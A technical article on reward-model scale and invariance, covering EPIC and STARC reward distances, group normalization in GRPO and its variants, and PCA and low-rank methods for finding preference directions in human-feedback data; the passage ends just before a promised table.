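π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

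Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the shift cancels again. The scale of the reward appears only in the ratio r/β, so doubling both r and β leaves the policy unchanged.

Suppose the reference model gives response A with probability 0.2 and response B with probability 0.8, and people prefer A. With consistent raters, A's reward is 1.39 higher than B's. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of A by 4, from 1:4 to 1:1.

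| Raters | Prefer A | Difference in reward | Probability of A at β = 1 | Probability of A at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 80% | 1.39 | 50% | 80% |
| Twice as noisy | 67% | 0.69 | 33% | 50% |

The noisier raters value A just as much, but at the same β their reward model changes the language model less. Halving β corrects for this exactly. A value of β that works with one reward model is therefore a poor guide to the value that will work with another.

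### EPIC

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found striking differences between reward models in the range of their scores, and compared the models by rank correlation instead of distance. Ordinary distance between reward functions can be misleading, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*. For example, the rewards R and 1,000R are far apart even though they favour the same behaviour. The rewards 0.001R and −0.001R favour opposite behaviour but are close together.

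*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance called EPIC that ignores such differences. It covers tasks with many steps, in which an agent in state s takes action a, arrives in state s′ and receives R(s, a, s′). The agent maximizes its return, which is the sum of its rewards with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is below 1. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, for any function Φ of the state, is called potential shaping. Over a long run, all the added terms cancel except −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't influence, so the best policies stay the same.

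EPIC has two stages:

1. Canonicalize each reward, which means replacing it with a standard version that is the same for all shaped copies:

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here the states S and S′ and the action A are drawn independently from fixed distributions.
2. Compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for ρ = 1, 0.71 for ρ = 0 and 1 for ρ = −1.

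The canonical version removes shaping and constant shifts, and the correlation removes any positive factor.

For a single response to a prompt, let the prompt be the state, the response be the action and γ = 0. Shaping then adds −Φ(x), a per-prompt offset that the Bradley–Terry model also leaves undetermined, and canonicalizing subtracts each prompt's mean reward. Suppose one reward model gives two responses to a first prompt 1 and 3, and two responses to a second prompt 2 and 6. Another model gives the same responses 30 and 50, then 0 and 40. The raw scores have a correlation of 0.43 and a distance of 0.53. After subtracting the prompt means, the first model's scores are −1, 1, −2 and 2, and the second model's are ten times as large, so the distance is 0.

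Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the return that an agent loses under reward R_A by following the best policy for R_B. It is at most

16K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and K is the largest factor by which either policy makes a transition more often than the coverage distribution does. This guarantee is weak unless D is small. By a simple estimate, regret can never exceed 2√K ‖R_A‖/(1 − γ), so the bound adds information only when D is below 1/(8√K), which is at most 0.125.

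### Dependence on the data

The coverage distribution affects the distance because the correlation is an average over it. In the two-prompt example, a third model with centered scores of −1, 1, 2 and −2 would agree with the first model on the first prompt and reverse its scores on the second. Its distance from the first model is 0.89 if the prompts are equally common and 0.55 if the first is nine times as common.

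Gleave and colleagues tested this in a maze where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They compared learned rewards with the true reward over transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They also built a "Mirage" reward, which equals the true reward except near one distant point, where it is higher than at the goal.

| Reward | Distance, random policy | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return after training |
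|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2. Every distribution ranks the three learned rewards in the same order, which matches the order of their returns. Mirage looks almost perfect unless the data include the distant point, but an agent trained on it gets the lowest return.

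Broader coverage can also create problems. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC pairs states independently, so it evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike their training data, and the rewards are inaccurate on such transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) examines the errors that arise when a sample lacks many of the transitions that canonicalization needs.

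### STARC

Skalse and colleagues criticize the regret bound of EPIC for comparing the loss with the size of the reward. Shaping can make a reward as large as one likes without changing what an agent can gain, so a loss may look small beside ‖R_A‖ and still be most of what was available. They propose a family of distances, called STARC metrics, which one computes for a particular environment in three steps:

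1. Canonicalize. One method replaces R(s, a, s′) with E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)], where S′ is the state that actually follows and V is the expected return under some fixed policy.
2. Divide the result by its size, using any norm.
3. Measure the distance between the two normalized rewards.

Averaging over S′ removes one more irrelevant difference. If an action leads to either of two states at random, moving reward from one outcome to the other can leave the action's expected reward unchanged, but EPIC still counts the original and altered reward functions as different.

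A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that the worst-case regret, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible returns, lies between two constant multiples of the distance, so this normalized regret is low exactly when the distance is small. Gleave and colleagues had observed that no distance can provide such a lower bound in every environment, because regret is always zero where actions have no effect. STARC metrics avoid this problem by depending on the environment, so their values may change when the environment does.

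Any two STARC metrics agree up to constant factors, but they can still rank two similar rewards differently. In a test on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC metric with the same Euclidean norm. Using sums of absolute values instead raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. With EPIC's canonicalization, a poor choice of norms lowered the correlation to 0.052. Estimating distances from samples also introduces error. In a continuous robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and its own shaped copy was 0.90 instead of 0, though a random reward (1.38) and the reversed reward (1.71) were still further away.

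### Applying the distances to newer reward models

*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to compare rewards from vision-language models with the true rewards of control tasks, and finds that fine-tuning reduces the distance between them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies methods that repeatedly revise a reward function. It finds almost no rank correlation between EPIC distance to a reference reward and benchmark score (−0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another). A low distance guarantees low regret only for optimal policies, and in practice a reward unlike the reference may be easier to learn from.

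Work on text usually uses only part of the method. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) scales each reward model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 before comparing their distributions. This removes one overall shift and one scale factor per model, but shifts that vary from prompt to prompt still count as differences, even though preference data do not determine them. *ResponseRank* (2025) introduces a correlation between predicted and true differences in utility, and cites EPIC as a precedent for using a measure that ignores shift and scale.

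For language models, ignoring scale can be a mistake. The reward models of the consistent and the noisy raters have an EPIC distance of 0, but at β = 1 they lead to probabilities of 50 and 33 per cent for response A. Both EPIC and STARC compare policies by expected reward, without a penalty for diverging from the reference model.

### Adding rewards with different units

Developers often train on several rewards at once, such as correctness, format and length. The simplest method is to add them. Suppose answer A scores 3 points for helpfulness and is 200 tokens long, answer B scores 2 points and is 50 tokens long, and the total reward is the helpfulness score minus the number of tokens.

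| Unit of length | Total for A | Total for B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | B |
| 1,000 tokens | 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 | 2 − 0.05 = 1.95 | A |

A weight on length sets how many points to subtract per token. A is preferable if the weight is less than 1/150 of a point per token. Fixed weights are consistent as long as the developer converts them whenever a unit changes. But it is hard to know what weight one wants, especially when the rewards come from models whose units nobody chose.

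Standardizing each reward over a dataset removes the units, but the trade-off between rewards then depends on how much each one varies in that dataset. If response A is 1 point more helpful than response B but 150 tokens longer, the choice between them can depend on the dataset. When the standard deviations are 1 point for helpfulness and 100 tokens for length, A gains 1 for helpfulness and loses 1.5 for length, so B scores higher. When the standard deviation of length is 300 tokens, A loses only 0.5 for length and scores higher.

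### Normalizing within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train reasoning models, standardizes within a much smaller set. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and gives each an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Subtracting the mean removes the additive shift that the Bradley–Terry model leaves undetermined. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes a separate scale factor for each prompt, even though preference data determine that scale.

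Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this division gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. Take groups of eight answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Correct answers | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.53 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

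The division multiplies the centered rewards by 1.9 in the evenly split group and by 2.8 in the other. The average size of an advantage is still larger in the even group (0.94 against 0.62), so *What Broke & Why* (2026) overstates the effect when it describes the formula as nearly whispering about contested prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact effect for large groups. If p is the share of correct answers, GRPO weights an improvement in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and 10 at p = 0.01.

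Dr. GRPO, the remedy from Liu, Chen and colleagues, drops the division and also removes a bias in how GRPO treats long answers, so their results don't isolate the effect of scale. Separate tests of the division had mixed outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained a model to express its uncertainty, and dropping the division raised scores by 0.06 on average. In a tool-calling task with two rewards, dropping the division prevented a model from learning the required format at all.

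### Normalizing each reward separately

The tool-calling result comes from Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), who propose a method called *GDPO*. GRPO loses information about the individual rewards when it is applied to their sum. For two responses scored on two rewards of 0 or 1, the totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. GDPO standardizes each reward within the group, adds the results, and then standardizes over the batch. Before the last step, a response that scores higher on both rewards gets 1.41, and one that scores higher on one and ties on the other gets 0.71.

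GDPO doesn't depend on the unit of any reward, but its exchange rate between rewards changes from group to group. Suppose one of four responses earns only the first reward, two earn only the second, and one earns neither. GRPO gives the first three responses the same advantage, 0.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the response with the rarer reward and 0.37 to each of the other two. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that normalizing before adding preserves such differences in general. Normalizing before adding can also erase a trade-off. If a group contains only answers A and B from the length example, A gets 0.71 for helpfulness and −0.71 for length, and B gets the reverse, so the two answers tie however much longer A is.

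In one example, Liu, Dong and colleagues expect GDPO to provide a signal when three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. With equal weights it provides none, because the standardized rewards, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), cancel.

In the tool-calling experiment, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. The table shows averages over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

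| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The difference in units may explain the failure without the division. When responses differ only in format, their centered rewards are at most 1 in size, but differences in correctness can make them several times larger. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the format signal in groups where correctness is constant.

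In mathematics, Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Both rewards were 0 or 1, so there was no mismatch of units to correct. On problems from the AIME competition, three models were 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate when trained with GDPO than with GRPO, and fewer of their answers exceeded the limit. On the other benchmarks, accuracy results were mixed for the two larger models. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often a model exceeded the limit, because short answers were much easier to produce than correct ones. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this change raised the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, though it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

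*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the plain sum of rewards and changes only the standard deviation that GRPO divides it by. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so a reward with large values can dominate it. In the paper's example, one of three rewards accounts for 91 per cent of the variance. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations. On four programming benchmarks, this raised the average share of problems solved by a seven-billion-parameter model from 47.3 to 51.5 per cent, compared with 48.9 per cent for GDPO. CorrGRPO also came first at three smaller model sizes.

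These gains can't come from a better balance between the rewards. All responses in a group share the same divisor, so changing it affects how much each prompt counts but not which responses the training favours. The sum in the numerator still depends on the unit of each reward. CorrGRPO also loses GRPO's invariance to the overall scale of the rewards, so multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the advantages by 10.

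| Method | What sets the exchange rate between rewards | Same after a new unit for one reward? | Same after one factor for all rewards on a prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, Dr. GRPO | Weights and units | No | No |
| Standardization over a dataset | Weights and spread in the dataset | Yes | No |
| GRPO | Weights and units | No | Yes |
| GDPO | Weights and spread in each group | Yes | Yes |
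| CorrGRPO | Weights and units | No | No |

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO is still a form of implicit weighting, in which conflicting preferences interfere with each other. The table supports the claim that GDPO is implicit weighting, since every method has an exchange rate.

### When the scale carries information

The Bradley–Terry difference in reward between two responses is 0.04 if people prefer one of them 51 per cent of the time, and 4.6 if they prefer it 99 per cent of the time. With two responses per prompt, GRPO gives both cases the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. A near-tie then changes the model as much as an almost unanimous preference. It is less clear how much this matters in training. On a dataset of survey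 opinions, the paper found that the division had no clear effect with two responses and gave slightly worse results with four.

A large difference in reward shows that people agree on which response is better, but they may not care much about the difference. For example, almost everyone may prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, though few would mind the mistake much. Keeping the Bradley–Terry scale therefore preserves information about how consistently people prefer one response to another. Learning how much better a response is requires other data, such as ratings.

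Preferences between responses to the same prompt don't determine the constant added to all of that prompt's rewards, but this constant can still be informative. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used reward models to select the best 30 per cent of responses from a pool covering many prompts, as a developer might to build a training set. It made the selection once with the raw scores and once after subtracting each prompt's mean score on separately generated responses. This subtraction is the canonicalization that EPIC would apply to single responses, and it never changes the ranking within a prompt.

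On the HelpSteer data, random selection gave an average helpfulness of 2.83 on a 0-to-4 scale, and selection by raw scores gave 3.20 to 3.33. Subtracting each prompt's mean score lowered the result for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and shifted selections from prompts with generally good responses towards prompts with poor ones. The two largest drops were in models trained only on pairwise preferences, so training had made the mean scores differ usefully between prompts even though its objective did not require this. The size of the effect depends on the data, because prompts account for about a quarter of the variance in HelpSteer ratings but almost none in HelpSteer2.

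Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained models with and without a term that matches each prompt's mean reward to its mean rating. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the term slightly lowered the accuracy of comparisons between responses to the same prompt, from 76.1 to 75.3 per cent, but raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points. A developer needs the prompt's mean reward when selecting across prompts, but can ignore it when choosing the best of several responses to one prompt.

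## Directions found in preference data and human feedback

A reward model with a single reward head gives a response the same reward for every user, although people disagree about what makes a good answer. Several research groups have therefore looked for more than one preference in the same dataset. Some search for directions in the embeddings of responses, which are usually a model's last activations. Others estimate weights on features that describe the responses, such as length or ratings.

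### Principal components as reward heads

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, obtain many reward heads from ordinary comparisons without training any of them:

1. For each pair of responses, subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one. Call the difference z.
2. Run PCA on these differences. Each principal component w becomes a reward head, which gives a response with embedding h the reward wᵀh.
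3. For a new user, compute each head's average Bradley–Terry loss on a few of the user's comparisons. Then add up the first 100 heads, with weights proportional to exp(−loss).

The study used 550,000 preference pairs and the embeddings of two open reward models. It tested the heads on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and on RPR, which covers more specific qualities such as humour and scientific rigour. Each adaptation used 15 comparisons on RewardBench and 5 on RPR.

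| Accuracy (%) | Gemma 2B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, RPR | Llama 3 8B, RewardBench | Llama 3 8B, RPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 73.3 | 71.4 | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| Random heads, uniform | 78.7 | 84.8 | 85.7 | 82.3 |
| Random heads, Gaussian | 78.6 | 77.1 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| PCA heads | 81.4 | 90.0 | 88.5 | 93.1 |

The PCA heads did best in every column. But the single trained head doesn't use the user's comparisons, so the random heads are a fairer baseline. With Gemma, the better set of random heads achieved about 70 per cent of the PCA heads' improvement over the single trained head.

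Some individual heads were also very accurate. The tenth Gemma head chose the more humorous answer in 96 per cent of cases, compared with 69 per cent for the trained head. Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 heads on the test data, which had little more than 80 comparisons for some qualities. Even if all 100 heads chose at random, the best would score about 64 per cent, so luck alone does not explain the 96 per cent.

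The paper's theoretical argument for using PCA does not work, however. Luo and colleagues center the differences, add a penalty λ‖w‖² to the Bradley–Terry objective and approximate its slope for small rewards. This gives

Cw = (2λ/c)w

where C is the covariance of the differences. The equation looks like the one for a principal component, but the constant c is −1/4, and a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The only solution is w = 0, because centering has removed the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. If one instead fixes the length of w at 1, the same approximation selects the direction with the smallest variance.

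A better explanation for the heads' success may be that the embeddings come from reward models, which are trained to separate good responses from bad ones. In both models, the first head had the highest overall accuracy. When the embeddings came from an ordinary language model, PCA heads beat the trained head by 7 points on RewardBench and 5 on RPR. The paper reports these gains as 7.8 and 26 per cent, but those figures match the comparison with random heads.

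PCA hardly uses the preference labels. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns their embedding difference z into −z, which leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so the labels affect the covariance only through the mean. The components therefore describe how responses differ, and people's preferences enter mainly when the user's comparisons set the weights. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) call the first measurable preferences and the second expressed preferences. They ran PCA on embedding differences from seven preference datasets and asked a language model to describe the components. On average, 4.9 of 32 components had a description that significantly matched the data, compared with 12.7 of the 32 coordinates with the largest variance and 19.6 of 32 features from a sparse autoencoder.

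Rescaling the embeddings changes the heads. If D multiplies every embedding and a is a principal component of the new differences, the head gives the reward aᵀDh. In the old coordinates, its readout vector is w = Dᵀa, which satisfies

GCw = λw, with G = DᵀD

where λ is now the component's variance. With the earlier covariance matrix [[4, 1], [1, 1]], the first head is (0.96, 0.29). Dividing the first coordinate by 10 before PCA gives a head that equals (0.01, 0.99) in the old coordinates. For a pair with z = (3, −1), the original head gives the chosen response a reward 2.6 higher than the rejected one, and the new head gives it a reward 0.96 lower. The scores of the two heads have a correlation of 0.62, so they are different reward functions and not the same function in different units.

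Real reward models can be rescaled in this way because their embeddings come after the gains of the final normalization. Two models with identical rewards could therefore yield different PCA heads. Luo and colleagues normalize the features before weighting the heads, but only after using PCA to find the heads. To measure the effect, one could move the gains into the trained head, check that the rewards stay the same, and rerun PCA.

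The choice of heads also affects how the paper compares qualities. For each pair of qualities, it correlates their weights across the 100 heads, and finds 0.87 for storytelling and humour and −0.46 for scientific rigour and chat. A different set of heads would have different weights, so these correlations could change. Correlating the combined rewards over a set of responses would compare the fitted preferences without depending on how they are split among the heads.

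### Named axes and the variance they capture

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, name their axes before finding the corresponding directions, whereas principal components come without names. A language model lists reasons for choosing each of two options, condenses the reasons into K axes such as "privacy" or "humor intensity", and judges which options score higher on each axis. A regression then finds the readout vector that best predicts each axis's scores from 4,096-dimensional embeddings.

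To evaluate a set of axes, they calculate how much of the variance between options it captures. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the axes, this coverage is

coverage = tr(VᵀCV) / tr(C)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. PCA gives the highest coverage possible for K axes, so they also report the ratio of the two. The table works out the PCA coverage from their figures.

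| Domain | K | Coverage of named axes | Coverage of PCA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 10 | 15.1% | 26% | 57.8% |
| Movies | 10 | 14.6% | 31% | 46.8% |
| Wines | 15 | 17.2% | 32% | 53.0% |
| Language model responses | 15 | 6.2% | 43% | 14.4% |

Rotating the coordinates or multiplying them all by the same factor leaves coverage and the ratio to PCA unchanged, but multiplying them by different factors can change both to almost any value. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 9 and 1, and the only named axis lies along the second. The axis covers 10 per cent of the total variance, which is 11 per cent of what the first principal component covers. Multiplying the second coordinate by 6 raises its variance to 36, the coverage to 80 per cent and the ratio to 100 per cent, although the axis still ranks all options in the same order. After whitening, which gives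 every direction the same variance, any K axes have a ratio of 100 per cent, including random ones.

The scores also depend on which options one compares. Wojtowicz and colleagues draw both options at random from the whole collection. Two language model responses drawn this way usually answer different prompts, so differences in topic add to the total variance. But users only choose between answers to the same prompt, and the named axes describe qualities such as clarity and conciseness. The added variance may be one reason the ratio is only 14.4 per cent. One could check this by comparing only responses to the same prompt.

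High coverage is easier to reach with a small collection. The embeddings of 100 films vary in at most 99 directions, so ten random perpendicular directions within that space would cover 10 per cent of the variance on average. The regression builds its axes from the films' embeddings, so 10 per cent is a reasonable baseline for the 14.6 per cent in the table. Ten such directions drawn from all 4,096 dimensions would cover only 0.24 per cent on average.

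Predicting people's choices is a better test of how useful the axes are than the share of variance they capture. In two experiments, 153 people judged moral dilemmas and 152 chose between films, each making 20 choices. Preference models that used the ten named axes predicted held-out choices more accurately than models that used ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for the dilemmas and 6.8 for the films. In a larger comparison, the named axes also did at least as well as the first ten principal components, although they captured only about half as much variance.

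The named axes may outperform random directions partly because of scale. The random directions span all 4,096 dimensions, so their scores have about one-sixtieth the variance of the named axes' scores. A model needs larger weights to get the same effect from these smaller scores, which makes the penalty on squared weights about 60 times as large. Giving all the scores equal variance before fitting would remove this difference.

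Scale also matters in other versions of the experiments, where participants could give feedback in words by correcting statements such as "You aren't into action intensity". The deployed method turns each answer into a number based on the spread of options along that axis, and uses the average as a prior guess for the axis's weight. Doubling the values on an axis therefore doubles the guess, although the correct weight would halve. The method again treats a quantity that scales like an activation as if it were a weight. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried guesses that don't depend on the spread. These worked best for moral dilemmas, while the deployed method worked best for films. They did not try guesses inversely proportional to the spread, which would rescale correctly.

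### What a low-rank reward model determines

Eldagla and colleagues look for the preferences of individual users. They build on a method called LoRe (low-rank reward modelling), in which user u's reward for a response with embedding h is

r_u = hᵀVw_u

The K columns of V are basis rewards that all users share, and w_u contains user u's weights on them. Reward Basis Decomposition writes these weights as w_u = w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is common to the population and δ_u is specific to user u.

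Single columns of V have no meaning, because for any invertible K × K matrix R one can make the changes

V → VR, w → R⁻¹w

without affecting any reward. Suppose the basis rewards are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a user has weights of 1 and 1. With R = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the basis rewards become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the weights become 0 and 1. The user seems to have lost interest in the first basis reward, but the product Vw is still (1, 1). A column's cosine with a concept such as "helpfulness" can also take any value, depending on R.

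Eldagla and colleagues interpret only the products Vw̄ and V(w̄ + δ_u), because these don't depend on R. Their penalty on large weights also uses only such products, so it doesn't constrain R. But the products are readout vectors, so their lengths and cosines still depend on the units of h, as does the penalty.

LoRe removes most of the freedom in R by requiring each user's weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1, so a user cannot penalize what a basis reward favours. On synthetic users with opposing tastes, LoRe was correct in 51 per cent of cases with one column and needed two columns to reach 88.8 per cent. Reward Basis Decomposition, which allows negative weights, reached 89.0 per cent with one column.

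On real data, the terms for individual users did not help. Eldagla and colleagues used embeddings from the Skywork reward model and two datasets that record who made each choice. For 200 users of the Community Alignment dataset, their method was 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the original reward head, and LoRe was 3.2 points less accurate. Setting every user's term δ_u to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 points, well within the variation between runs. The result was similar for users with at least 200 comparisons, and also without the penalty on δ_u. For 60 new users, learning a personal term from 5 comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and learning it from 50 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points.

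On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a user's own reward predicted their choices no better than another user's reward did. On synthetic data, the user's own reward was 40 points better. The method also recovered an artificial preference that the researchers added to PRISM's embeddings, raising accuracy from 54 to 83 per cent. But the weakest signal they added was half the median length of an embedding difference. If the differences spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, a typical one has 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so the artificial signal was about 32 times as large as that component. The test shows that the method can find a very strong personal preference, but Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that real users may have weaker ones.

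Other work suggests that individual differences exist but are hard to use. When Chen and colleagues added interactions with demographics, stated priorities or reported reasons to their pooled model of PRISM ratings, its predictive score of 65.6 fell by 0.05 to 0.32 points, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. Movva and colleagues personalized a single feature on Community Alignment, whether an answer uses paragraphs or lists. They estimate that 18 per cent of annotators prefer paragraphs, against the general trend. Learning this preference from up to 16 conversations per person improved the AUROC by up to 1.1 per cent. Estimating one well-chosen weight needs less data than estimating eight weights on an arbitrary basis, which may explain why an effect appeared only with the simpler method.

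### Perpendicular vectors with similar scores

Eldagla and colleagues ask whether the population direction Vw̄ differs from the reward head they started with. The answer looks very different depending on whether they use cosines or score correlations.

| Readout vectors compared | Cosine | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Population direction and original head, PRISM | 0.012 | 0.63 |
| Population direction and original head, Community Alignment | 0.055 | 0.75 |
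| Population directions from the two datasets | 0.033 | 0.61 |
| Population directions from two halves of the Community Alignment users | 0.37 | 0.92 |

The last row is the clearest example because its two vectors estimate the same thing from different people. The direction from each half of the people predicted the other half's choices almost as well as the other half's own direction did, yet the cosine between the two directions was only 0.37. The correlation, which no invertible linear map changes, is a more accurate measure of their similarity. Most of the difference between the vectors must lie along directions in which the embeddings hardly vary.

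On Community Alignment, removing the original head's component from the population direction takes away only 0.3 per cent of the vector's squared length, but the correlation between its scores and the head's falls from 0.75 to 0.08. These figures imply that a vector along the head produces scores that vary about 13 times as much as those of a population direction of the same length. The ratio for PRISM is about 10.

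The paper concludes that the population direction is a distinct preference, partly because removing the head component did not change its accuracy. This is true for PRISM, where accuracy went from 63.3 to 62.9 per cent, but on Community Alignment it fell from 70.5 to 66.3 per cent. That is still higher than the original head's 63.6 per cent, so training on these users added something new. But the two reward functions overlap much more than one would expect from a cosine of 0.055.

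Another comparison in the paper has a similar weakness. When the features of a sparse autoencoder are ranked by how well their decoder vectors align with each readout vector, the population direction and the head share only one or two of their top 50 features. This ranking gives equal weight to a step of length 1 along every decoder vector, even if some features are usually much more active than others. Multiplying each feature's effect on the reward by the standard deviation of its coefficient would rank the features by how much they change rewards in practice.

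### Concept directions and the text behind them

Eldagla and colleagues interpret the population direction by comparing it with the directions of eleven concepts. For each concept, a language model writes pairs of responses that differ in that quality, and the concept's direction is the difference between the mean embeddings of the two groups. Seven concepts had a larger cosine with the population direction than random vectors would. The concepts overlap heavily (the directions for safety and values have a cosine of 0.98), so these seven findings are not independent.

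All eleven cosines with the population direction were between 0.02 and 0.08 in size, while those with the original head were mostly between 0.25 and 0.49. It would be wrong to infer that the head responds more strongly to these concepts. For a concept direction v, dividing the change in reward by the standard deviation of the reward gives a number without units:

wᵀv / √(wᵀCw)

If the head's scores also vary 13 times as much as the population direction's here, its cosines need to be 13 times as large to have the same effect relative to the spread of rewards. For helpfulness, the head's cosine is 0.49 and the population direction's is 0.065, a ratio of only 7.6. Relative to that spread, the population direction would respond more strongly to helpfulness than the head does. The concept comparison used a separate fit with 941 users, so confirming this would require measuring the spread for that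 fit.

Scale also affects the synthetic users, each of whom has positive or negative weights on several concepts. The researchers first divide each concept's score by its standard deviation, and these standard deviations differ by a factor of five. To write a user's preference as a readout vector for the embeddings, they therefore divide each weight by the concept's standard deviation. According to the paper, users whose concept weights look distinct can have readout vectors with a cosine of about 0.95, so the researchers test for distinctness after scaling.

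For example, two users might have weights (1, 1) and (−1, 1) on two perpendicular concepts with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. The cosine between these weights is 0. Dividing each weight by its concept's standard deviation gives (1, 5) and (−1, 5), which have a cosine of 24/26 = 0.92. But if the two concept scores are uncorrelated, the users' rewards are too, and one user's choices are little help in predicting the other's. Testing whether users are distinct after scaling makes sense for the paper because it measures recovery by matching users by cosine. However, this test can reject users with quite different preferences, which a test based on the correlation of their rewards would not do.

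Concept directions also depend on which language model wrote the text. For six concepts, Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models the same prompts and compared the resulting directions.

| Concept | Cosine between the two generators' directions |
|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.25 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.67 |

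Directions from two halves of the same generator's text had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99, so sampling noise does not explain why the two generators' directions differ. Whitening the embeddings could change the figures in the table, but it could not make the directions equal. The two generators express "repetition" differently, and we cannot establish which version is right by choosing different units.

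Two directions with a negative cosine can both have a positive product with the same readout vector. The negative cosine between the two repetition directions therefore doesn't show, as the paper infers, that the sign of repetition's alignment with the population direction is unstable. High agreement between the generators doesn't guarantee a stable sign either. Creativity has a cosine of −0.022 with the population direction, and given an agreement of 0.95, the other generator's version could have any cosine between −0.32 and 0.28. The reliable test is to compare the sign of wᵀv for both versions. When the researchers repeated their comparison with the second generator, the concepts kept the same order, but diversity was no longer significant. They recommend naming the generator or averaging over several.

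### Ratings, length and learned features

Named features avoid some of these problems, but their weights still have units. In *HelpSteer*, response length has a standard deviation of 427 characters, so a weight of 0.5 rating points per 1,000 characters is 0.21 points per standard deviation. In a dataset where length varied twice as much, the same weight would be 0.43 points per standard deviation, even if people cared about length to the same degree. Standardizing the features changes the predictions of a regression with a penalty on squared weights, but not those of an ordinary regression.

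Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the embeddings of two responses, then use its features and the difference in length to predict which response people prefer. They measure each feature's importance in two ways, by its standardized coefficient and by the change in the predicted win rate when the feature is more present in one response than in the other. A rare feature has a small standard deviation and therefore a small standardized coefficient, but its rarity does not affect the change in win rate.

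The two measures can rank features differently, as they do for four features from PRISM. The last column gives an estimate of the standardized coefficient, calculated from the other two columns. This estimate assumes that each feature is either absent or equally strong in one of the responses, and that the responses are otherwise evenly matched.

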